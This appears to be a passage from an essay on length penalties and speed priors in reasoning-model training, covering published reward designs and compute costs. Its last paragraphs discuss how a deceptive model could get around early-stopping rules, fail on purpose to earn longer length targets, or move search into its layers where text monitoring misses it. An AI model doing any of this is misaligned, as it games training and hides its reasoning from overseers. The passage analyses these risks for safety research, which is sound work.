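Some published rewards move in that direction. The reward used for Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5 raises or lowers a correct answer's score according to where its length falls between the shortest and longest attempts at the same question. An extra 10,000 tokens among long answers then lowers the reward no more than an extra 1,000 among short ones. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), other researchers use a more lenient penalty for long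 answers, or apply the penalty only when accuracy is high enough. *Not All Tokens Matter* proposes rewarding length at first and penalizing it only after accuracy stops improving.

Even the plain cutoff may work better than Liu and colleagues' results suggest. *DLER* (2025) attributes earlier losses of accuracy to how researchers ran the reinforcement learning, not to the cutoff. It reports that a better procedure, with limits that tighten on questions the model already answers reliably, shortened reasoning by up to 70% without a loss of accuracy.

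*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. A length penalty also shortened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A larger network can store more rules and do more in each pass, so it may need to write out fewer steps.

### What computation costs developers

Developers have a reason to penalize computation even if they don't care how a model reasons, because longer episodes mean fewer episodes for the same money. A trillion tokens of reinforcement learning is enough for about 98 million answers of 10,177 tokens, or 284 million of 3,520. Users also wait longer for long answers, and pay more if the price is per token. Loops inside a network have similar drawbacks. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop is a full pass through the shared layers,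 so response time and the memory needed by a standard implementation both grow with the number of loops.

We can express these costs as a charge in a training reward. If a correct answer is worth one dollar and a million tokens cost ten dollars, 10,000 more tokens are worth writing if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least ten percentage points. That is a linear charge of one percentage point per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the rate in the invented example above. Graves suggested setting τ this way when the financial costs of time and errors are known. At ten dollars per million tokens, the developer of a system for difficult research problems would pay for far more reasoning than the developer of a customer-service assistant.

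Pressure to compute less shapes how a model computes when developers penalize computation in the reward, because training then changes the weights that produce the reasoning. A limit on reasoning length creates this pressure only on problems that reach the limit. Choosing a smaller network or fewer loops only caps the amount of computation.

Colognese, in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, saw the commercial motive as an advantage for safety, since companies may need little persuading to adopt speed priors that also save them money. He also described how a deceptive policy could get around these priors by putting off a key part of a problem so that an early-stopping rule gives it more time to think. Adjustable length targets may have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues judge a problem's difficulty by how often the model solves it, so a model that failed on purpose could get a longer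 target.

A per-token penalty also doesn't discourage search within a forward pass, which takes the same amount of compute whatever the network does with it. Penalizing only written tokens therefore favors moving search into the layers. Transformers can learn to look ahead within each move, so such a shift is possible, at least over short distances. If that happened, counting backtracking in the text would understate how much the model searches, and researchers would have to examine its activations, as they did with the Sokoban networks.
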